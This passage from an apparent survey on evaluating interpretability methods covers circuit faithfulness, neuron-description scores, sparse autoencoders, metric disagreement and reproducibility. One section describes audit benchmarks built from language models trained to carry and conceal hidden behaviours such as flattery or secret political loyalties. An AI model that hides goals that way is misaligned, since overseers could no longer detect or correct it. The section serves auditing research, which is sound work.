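| Values from an applicant with the same history but no income | 4 | 4 | 57% | 0% |

All of these scores are correct. The history part accounts for all of the difference from the applicant in the third row and none of the difference from the applicant in the fourth. A circuit's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the evaluator states what the switched-off parts output.

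### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still omit a backup. With zero as the replacement, a circuit of the history part and the employer's part scores 7 out of 7, although the bank's part would take over if the employer's part failed. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who published the best-known circuit in a language model in 2023, test for this by switching off some of the circuit's own parts, K, in both the circuit and the whole network:

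incompleteness = largest value of |m(C without K) − m(N without K)| over all K within C

Without the employer's part, the circuit outputs 4 and the whole network still outputs 7, so incompleteness is 3. Adding the bank's part to the circuit reduces incompleteness to 0.

Minimality checks that every part v in the circuit is needed:

minimality of v = largest value of |m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)| over all K within the rest of C

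Removing the employer's part from the larger circuit changes nothing while the bank's part is on. With the bank's part off, removing the employer's part lowers the output from 7 to 4, so it scores 3 and belongs in the circuit. The part that reads the irrelevant field scores 0 no matter which other parts are off, so it doesn't belong. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so in practice evaluators can test only some of them.

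### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The output m is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The circuit recovered 87% of the whole model's logit difference.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much that figure depended on the procedure. Wang and colleagues had switched off whole components by replacing their outputs with averages. Switching off individual connections (edges) between components instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% for the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had specified. When whole components were switched off, using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score.

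The score even depended on whether the percentages were calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On real sentences, some of these percentages ran into the tens of thousands, so the average can look good even when the circuit fails on many sentences.

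Miller and colleagues also examined tiny networks built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. In one network, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input preserves this information and makes the connection look unnecessary, while replacing them with zeros destroys it and makes the connection look essential. An earlier evaluation had marked down three automated search methods for missing such connections. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same replacement method as the searches, all three recovered it perfectly.

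### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

Mueller and colleagues reduce this freedom by fixing the tasks, the models and the alternative input that supplies the replacement values. They also score methods rather than single circuits. A method ranks the network's edges, and the evaluator measures the faithfulness f of circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of them:

CPR = area under f, plotted against the share of edges kept

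CMD = area between f and 1

An explanation gets a high CPR by finding the parts that help the model do the task, and a low CMD by matching the model's behaviour, which means also including the parts that make the model worse at the task.

The benchmark includes a network that its makers trained to use a known circuit. For that network, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. These are some of the results for the task of completing sentences with the right name:

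| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Measuring the effect of each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating it from gradients, with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimating it from gradients, with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Estimating it from gradients at several points between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

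The exact method scores nearly perfectly on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that testing one edge at a time can miss joint effects, as it would with the two income parts.

On GPT-2, searching with values from another input looks far better than searching with averages, but the CMD test also uses values from another input. On the known circuit, where that advantage disappears, averages do slightly better. Some of the lead on GPT-2 therefore probably comes from the similarity between the search and the test, though one artificial network is not enough evidence to be sure.

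The area also gives little weight to small circuits, which people find much easier to understand. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the area, so CMD gives nearly the same score to a method that needs 1% of the edges as to one that needs 0.1%.

### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Changing the settings could alter the circuit more than resampling did. In one Llama model, two searches produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with 3 in common, yet the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 20% and 19% of inputs, respectively.

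They suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. However, many of their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the other two tasks, the same Llama model's circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. We can infer little from the instability of such circuits about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2's name-completion task, all drawn from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs, and the two most common statements named early layers and late layers.

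Much of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, statements that named only the layers differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The 27.1% figure is fairer, but still too high for anyone who needs two analysts to agree. Not all of the remaining disagreement is error, because some of the settings test different properties, such as whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour or necessary for it.

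Different circuits can both be right because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, models sometimes contain several imperfect copies of a mechanism, like the two income parts. Mahale checked for such copies and found that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.015), so copies are unlikely to explain most of the variation.

More careful searches do better. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between searches with three random seeds and different subsets of the data. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) made circuits more stable under resampling without reducing their faithfulness. It searched separately for each sentence template because different templates activate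 different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition built on MIB.

### Predicting activity from a description

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they gave it to GPT-4 again and asked how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or piece of a word) in some new text:

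simulation score = correlation between predicted and actual activity across all tokens

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Cheaper tests ask simpler questions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare simulation with three of them:

- Detection asks which texts activate the neuron.
- Fuzzing marks some tokens in a text and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.
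- Purity measures whether its strongest activity is reserved for the described concept.

A common score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples the scorer accepts and the share of inactive examples it rejects. A scorer that accepts every example gets 0.5.

These tests can disagree about the same description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one feature description that scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation.

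### Good predictions and little effect

A description can score highly even if it is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five picked at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

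Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to test 300 neuron descriptions that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the sentences that should have activated the described neuron did so, and the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) warns against relying on tests that mix top-activating texts with random ones, or that use only highly activating texts.

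They then tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. Suppose a group of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is". If we replace their activity with the values they have for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the activity of neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer no more often than doing the same to random neurons. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept did much better, which shows that the test could detect an effect.

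A description of when a neuron is active doesn't cover what its activity does, so it can fail the second test and still be true. But someone who wants to edit or monitor a model needs to know the neuron's effect, which a simulation score doesn't measure.

### Scoring well without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way evaluators prepare the test can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public library of model features, stores fuzzing examples that its software cut out around the most active token, so that token is usually in the centre. For 500 features of GPT-2, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that only counts the marks depends less on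 that reconstruction and scored 0.969.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score 0.979. Shuffling the descriptions among features is a better check. On text cut at random places, one model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the descriptions in that test.

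Scores also depend on the choice of test texts. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so the problem is worst when picking out individual features. Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores but made fuzzing scores unreliable.

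### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Most of these features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an SAE tries to rewrite a model's activity x as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's learned direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Developers check how closely the sum reproduces x and how well descriptions of the features predict their strengths.

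*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

A test on real language models compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or patterns of activity were partly or wholly fixed at random. On how well descriptions predicted the features, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and the random versions 0.87. On picking out a concept with a single feature, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the random versions 0.69. On changing one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the random versions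 0.73.

The best of these baselines was less constrained than "random" suggests. Its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction could therefore still learn a lot, reaching a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point. When the directions were frozen, the fact-changing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment shows that the usual metrics barely change when what an SAE can learn is severely restricted, but it does not show that SAEs learn nothing.

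In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on it. In many settings, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random models, especially large ones. The descriptions may well have been accurate, since the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

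MIB tests features by intervention. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and some features are thought to represent the carried 1. The evaluator replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If they do represent the carry, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. On easy science questions, interventions on one model's representation of its answer had the expected result 70% of the time with SAE features, 82% with ordinary neurons and 88% with directions trained for the purpose. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than neurons. For anyone who wants to control a model, an intervention test is more informative than a description score.

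### Language models with planted behaviours

Some evaluators train a language model to behave in a particular way and to hide it, then measure how much a tool helps an investigator find the behaviour:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models covering 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigates the models. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies. Models were easier to audit when developers had planted the behaviour by training them on documents about it rather than on examples of it.

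A planted behaviour is a known answer only if the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. Other prompts might have triggered the behaviours of the remaining six, but without this check, an evaluator could blame a tool for missing a behaviour that the model barely had.

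*Would this change your answer?* adds that developers implant these behaviours with narrow training, and that a tool's success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, in which case these tests would overstate how well tools that examine a model's internals work. Prompting tools got stronger results despite this possible disadvantage.

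### Explanations in terms of concepts

Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have, such as "lesion" or "blood vessel" in an image of the retina. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, mask parts of such an image, record how far the response for each concept changes, and train a simple stand-in model to predict those changes. They report five measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
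|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy | Agreement between the regions marked important and reference labels |
| Fidelity | R² = 1 − (squared error of the stand-in model / total squared variation), with more weight on lightly masked images |
| Faithfulness | Correlation between how much of the concept's evidence is masked and how far its response changes |
| Stability | Overlap between the explanations before and after adding a date or logo to the image |
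| Consistency | Standard deviation of a concept's importance over repeated runs |

One study compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, with concepts from a model that answers questions about images. MedSAM had higher fidelity (R² of 0.85) and located concepts better, while the question-answering model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some of the added marks.

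The names of these metrics can mislead, because fidelity here describes the stand-in model, and attribution accuracy measures agreement with clinical labels, which is closer to plausibility. The faithfulness score shows only that the "lesion" response depends on the part of the image that contains the lesion. To test whether a diagnosis depends on that response, an evaluator would have to change the response and see whether the diagnosis changes.

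## Do the metrics agree, and how is a metric itself tested?

Leave-one-out and Shapley values explain the same credit score differently. Faithfulness correlation ranks leave-one-out higher when it removes one feature at a time, but ranks Shapley values higher when it removes three. So the explanation methods disagree, and so do the metrics used to compare them. A metric can settle the disagreement between methods only if their ranking doesn't depend on which metric is used.

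### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about a prediction. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into metrics, such as

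rank agreement = share of the top k features that both explanations put in the same position

For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 with k = 11. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

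### Metrics that disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity. The table gives four methods' ranks, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst), on five of the faithfulness metrics for images, and their average rank over all eleven.

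| | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion | Region perturbation | ROAD | Sufficiency | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| LRP | 12 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 12.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 16 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 14.3 |

LRP attention, which uses LRP to filter a transformer's attention weights, ranks first on two of these metrics and last on another, but its average rank of 7.5 does not show this.

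Klein and colleagues trace some of the conflicts to how the metrics work. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output drops. Region perturbation also replaces patches, so it tests occlusion with nearly the same operation that occlusion uses. Deletion removes much smaller groups of pixels, and occlusion doesn't show which pixels within a patch matter.

LRP ranks first on sufficiency for a different reason. Sufficiency here checks whether inputs with similar heat maps get the same prediction, unlike DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name. Klein and colleagues add that the metric hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 photographs from 1,000 classes almost never contains enough from any one class.

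They also tested whether metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On images, the metrics usually passed this test for KernelSHAP and two related methods. For occlusion and three others, they passed in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass 10% of the time. The test has little power with so few metrics, so the ranks in the other 73% of cases needn't be random. The typical spread of ranks is more informative. For one convolutional network on 3D medical scans, the standard deviation of a method's eleven faithfulness ranks averaged 3.07. Random ranks among 14 methods would give about 3.8, so the metrics agreed only slightly more than chance.

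In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement when they applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read scanned documents. Five faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation and two based on deletion curves, correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-N, which like faithfulness correlation compares summed attributions with the effect of removing random subsets, correlated moderately with those five (about 0.5 to 0.65). Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with them.

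Monotonicity and Infidelity failed to agree with other metrics because they barely distinguished between the explanation methods. Monotonicity gives 1 if the output changes steadily as features are removed and 0 otherwise, so one noisy step is enough for a 0, and most explanations got 0. Infidelity, in the version that adds random noise to the input, gave nearly identical scores to all but two methods.

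DocXEval's metrics may also agree partly because its removal metrics all use the same feature groups and replacement values. LATEC's use black, random or average pixels depending on the metric, so some of the disagreement there probably comes from these different settings. But DocXEval's explanation methods use the same groups and replacement values as its metrics, which may favour methods that work by removal. Occlusion, which works by removal, was the most faithful method in DocXEval but only middling in LATEC.

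Rankings can also change with the model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. Klein and colleagues had found that rankings mostly carried over, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family, but they had tested only one transformer per type of data. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer variants but only one ordinary convolutional network. Their result is a good reason to repeat an evaluation on a new architecture, but weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

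Two of their metrics were also poor at separating good methods from bad. Faithfulness correlation barely distinguished the methods. A localisation metric that uses boxes drawn around objects gave the Grad-CAM family its highest scores, but Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test with the objects' exact outlines and found that most of that advantage came from how easy the boxes were to hit.

### MetaQuantus, step by step

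A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Only reliability can be checked without known answers, and *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* does this with MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing metrics:

1. Explain a set of predictions with several methods and score the explanations with the metric.
2. Make a minor disturbance that leaves the predicted class unchanged, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplying each weight by a number very close to 1. Explain and score again, and repeat this several times.
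3. Do the same with a disruptive disturbance, which is large enough to change the predicted class.
4. After the minor disturbance, calculate the p-value of a Wilcoxon test for a shift in the scores, and the share of methods that kept their rank. Both should be high.
5. After the disruptive one, calculate one minus the p-value, and the share of scores that got worse. Both should again be high.
6. Average the four numbers.

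These are the ImageNet results for three metrics, averaged over disturbances to the image and to the weights. Pixel-flipping is a version of deletion, and entropy is the measure of concentration from the discussion of clarity.

| | Minor: p-value | Minor: ranks kept | Disruptive: 1 − p-value | Disruptive: scores worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
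| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

In the ImageNet test, which compared three explanation methods, faithfulness correlation kept only 34% of ranks after disturbances too small to change any predicted class. Shuffling three methods at random would leave each one's rank unchanged a third of the time, so the metric's ranking on a single image was close to arbitrary. Averaging over many images may still give a stable ranking.

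The p-value is much less useful because the Wilcoxon test tests for a consistent shift, however small. If the scores move up and down at random, the p-value averages about 0.5 whether they move a little or a lot. This is probably why two such different metrics both scored close to 0.5. Entropy scored 0.20 even though its ranking never changed, most likely because the disturbances moved nearly every score slightly in the same direction.

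The disruptive test has a more basic problem when it disrupts the model. MetaQuantus runs the explanation method again on the disrupted model, and the method may still explain that model well. If random changes turn the credit formula into a + 2·max(b, c), the Shapley values become (1, 1, 1, 0), which describe the new formula as accurately as (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) described the old one. A valid faithfulness metric shouldn't give the new values a worse score, but MetaQuantus would rate the metric lower for not doing so. It is safer to leave the model unchanged and damage the explanation.

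### Agreement between repeated measurements

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their reliability tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters give the same person similar marks. They treat each image as a rater and ask whether the metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

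α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the rankings are the same on every image, and 0 means they are no more alike than random ones. They concluded that the metrics they tested could be unreliable on individual images and did not all measure the same thing.

Reliability also depends on the model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reports alphas of up to 0.88 for one network on an easy task (telling cars from cats) and 0.71 on ImageNet, while an older network never reached 0.6.

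A low alpha doesn't always mean the metric is flawed. For an applicant with no bank record of income (c = 0), leave-one-out and Shapley values both give (4, 3, 0, 0), so a perfect metric would rate the two methods equally. For the usual applicant the methods give different values, so a perfect metric might rate them differently. Tomsett and colleagues say that a valid metric must be reliable, but this is true only if the methods' true order is the same for every input.

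### Explanations known to be bad

Random explanations are the simplest control. If we average the deletion score over all 24 possible rankings of the four credit features, we get 0.571, compared with 0.371 for the best ranking. A method that scores around 0.57 does no better than a random ranking does on average. One applicant is not enough for this comparison, because two of the 24 rankings get the best score, so a random ranking has a one in twelve chance of matching it. Tomsett and colleagues also used an edge detector as a control.

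In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and LIME as a more realistic control, expecting a good metric to score them badly. They studied attributions that explain why a model is uncertain, calculated from how much its explanations vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The mathematics behind this calculation doesn't hold for methods that rely on random sampling, as SHAP and LIME do.

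Relative input stability failed this check on a wine-quality dataset. SHAP scored 4.5 (lower is better), while the three methods that met the mathematical conditions scored between 24 and 26. But when Schiller and colleagues reran SHAP on the same wine, the rank correlation between the two runs was 0.005, so the order of the features was essentially random.

The same SHAP runs scored 0.964 on cosine similarity, another measure of repeatability. The score was probably this high because SHAP gave all 11 features nearly equal attributions, with an entropy of 2.378 against a maximum of ln 11 = 2.398. Two lists of nearly equal values have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the features differently, and attributions that are always nearly equal will also look stable when the input changes.

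The most direct test of a metric's validity uses a model whose reliance on each feature is known. The evaluator scores a correct explanation and several wrong ones, and checks that the correct one scores best. ROAR failed such a test in Song and colleagues' two-feature example, where a map that contained no information about the model scored better than a faithful one. Passing is less conclusive, because the result may not carry over to more complex models. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make images with known answers, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match what they saw with more complex ones.

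### What a disagreement can mean

Noise is the first thing to rule out, because a metric that disagrees with itself can't agree with anything else. A standard result in test theory gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two metrics with a reliability of 0.6 each would correlate at only 0.6 even if they measured the same thing. Sensitivity-N could therefore be measuring the same thing as related metrics, despite its moderate correlations with them in DocXEval. More images or more repetitions would reduce this kind of disagreement.

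Noise can't explain all the disagreement between metrics, because they also disagree about the credit formula, which has no noise. In that case the metrics test different claims, as did the classifiers that judged chains of thought. Stating which claim each metric tests will help with this kind of disagreement, whereas more data won't.

Sometimes a property is defined too loosely to settle whether two metrics for it should agree. Schiller and colleagues define "conveyance" as how reliably uncertainty carries over to the attributions, and measure it with two metrics. The first pushes a feature far outside its normal range and checks whether that feature rises in the ranking. The second compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of what they should be. The correlation between the two metrics was close to zero. Noise may explain this on their image data, where the first metric's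 ranking of the methods varied almost at random from one image to the next. But even without noise, the definition doesn't require the two metrics to agree, and "faithfulness" is at least as broad a term.

Agreement between metrics also needs scrutiny, because the metrics may share a flaw. LATEC's three complexity metrics almost always agree, but Klein and colleagues distrust all three because the metrics treat each pixel separately. These metrics rate a compact patch over a bird's head as more complex than a few scattered dots, although most people would find the patch easier to read. Deletion, insertion and pixel-flipping also ranked methods similarly. ROAD, whose inventors designed it to correct a flaw in tests like these, correlated negatively with them. If ROAD's inventors are right about the flaw, the other three agree partly because they share it.

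### Several scores or one

Averaging several metrics is more accurate than using any one of them when they measure the same thing and their errors are independent, but explanation metrics rarely meet both conditions. An average over LATEC's faithfulness metrics counts removing pixels in small steps three times and ROAD once, so the result depends on how many variants of each test researchers have published. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) looks for redundant metrics within each family. Finding them would at least let evaluators keep one of each kind.

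Averaging across properties is worse, because a good score on one can offset failure on another. An example compares the Shapley values with an explanation that gives all 7 points to the irrelevant field d, whatever the applicant's records. Faithfulness here is the deletion score, rescaled so that the best possible ranking gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Robustness is the Explanation Reliability Index for the swap of income records, and clarity is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum.

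| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| All credit to d (0, 0, 0, 7) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The entirely wrong explanation gets the highest average score. It also gets the best average rank, because it comes first on two of the three properties. Giving faithfulness more weight would reverse the order, but the result would then depend on the evaluator's choice of weights.

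Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric separately, then report the average and standard deviation of the ranks within each property so that readers can see when the metrics disagree. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) follows their approach and favours methods that rank highly on both faithfulness and plausibility. This suits doctors who need maps they can recognise, but it penalises maps that faithfully show a model relying on the wrong features.

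A minimum standard for faithfulness avoids the problem in the table. The explanation that credits d has a raw deletion score of 0.571, exactly the average for a random ranking, so evaluators would reject it before considering its stability or brevity. For the explanations that pass, they can then report each remaining property separately and choose between them based on what the explanation is for.

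## What makes a metric result reproducible?

A minimum standard for faithfulness is of little use if two teams can test the same explanation and disagree about whether it passes. The leave-one-out explanation of the credit score gets a deletion score of 0.371 or 0.457, depending on which column holds the irrelevant field. A reader who is given only the 0.371 cannot tell why their own software returns 0.457.

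The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes three levels:

- A result is repeatable if the same team can obtain it again.
- It is reproducible if an independent team can obtain it with the original team's materials, such as its code and data.
- It is replicable if an independent team can obtain it with materials that it developed itself.

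ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "replicated" badge on a paper from before the change therefore means what "reproduced" means now.

For the credit score, another team reproduces the result by running the original script and replicates it by writing a new script from the description. The replication can fail without anyone making a mistake if the description leaves out how to order tied features. ACM also requires agreement "with stated precision", so a paper should specify whether the exact number, the ranking of methods or only the conclusion should match. A reproducible result can still be wrong. If the script divides the sum of the five outputs by six, everyone who runs it will get the same wrong score of 0.310.

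### Changing the settings until a method wins

In 2024, Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how much ordinary choices can change a result. They ran a deletion test on three explanation methods: LRP, KernelSHAP and saliency maps, which use the plain gradient at each pixel. These are the scores on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where lower is better:

| Pixels replaced with | Saliency | KernelSHAP | LRP |
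|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20.23 | 23.94 | 25.19 |
| A blurred copy | 22.96 | 24.87 | 19.31 |

Saliency ranks first when the replacement is noise, but switching to blurring moves LRP from last to first. Both replacements are common, so a paper could report either row without raising suspicion.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then asked how much an evaluator could gain by deliberately choosing settings. From published practice they took three values for the number of pixels replaced per step, three ways of replacing them (blurring and two kinds of noise), and the choice of whether to normalise the attributions. This gives 18 defensible combinations. *The Price of Freedom* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes searching such a set for a favourable result as an adversarial attack on the evaluation.

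A search that found the best settings for each method separately lowered the scores by 66% to 82% across four image datasets, but much of that drop probably comes from how the score is calculated. The score seems to add up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps. The usual settings for MNIST give 28 steps, so outputs between 0 and 1 could not add up to more than about 28, yet some of the scores exceed 50. Replacing twice as many pixels per step halves the number of steps and roughly halves the score, even if the explanation is no better. This could badly mislead someone comparing raw scores from two papers, but it can't change which method scores best within one comparison, because every method gets the same number of steps.

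The other search looked for settings that favour one method over its rivals. For a deletion test, it maximises

advantage = sum of the other methods' scores − score of the favoured method

The table shows which method came first under the usual settings and under those the search picked.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
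| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

An evaluator could make any of the three methods rank first on the chest X-rays. Saliency always ranked first on clothing and ImageNet, although its lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet almost vanished (74.21 against 74.66). The search may have missed other reversals, because it maximised the gap in scores rather than looking for settings in which the favoured method ranked first.

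### Ranking across all acceptable settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank. The evaluator ranks the M methods under every acceptable setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and calculates

mean resilience rank = average over settings of (rank / M)

With three methods, each setting contributes 0, 0.33 or 0.67, and lower is better for a deletion test. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Saliency ranked first on three of the four datasets under the usual settings, but last overall when all 18 settings were counted.

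The difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is too small to mean much, since their standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.31. The published figures also contain errors. The three averages for a dataset must add up to 1, but those for the chest X-rays add up to 0.91. On ImageNet, LRP has an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of zero, which would mean that every setting gave 0.26, but no single setting can give that value. The code is public, so another team could recalculate the figures.

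This ranking procedure prevents an evaluator from winning with one lucky setting. But the evaluator still decides which settings are acceptable and which explanation methods to include, and adding a fourth method can change the order of the other three. Ranks also don't show whether a method won narrowly or easily, and each additional setting requires more computation.

Averaging also gives every acceptable setting equal weight, even if the explanation's purpose favours some of them. For an evaluation of credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues separate the choices that the notice's purpose justifies from those it leaves open. An evaluator should fix the justified choices and average only over the open ones.

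### Other choices that change the number

Several other details can change a score, and papers can easily omit them.

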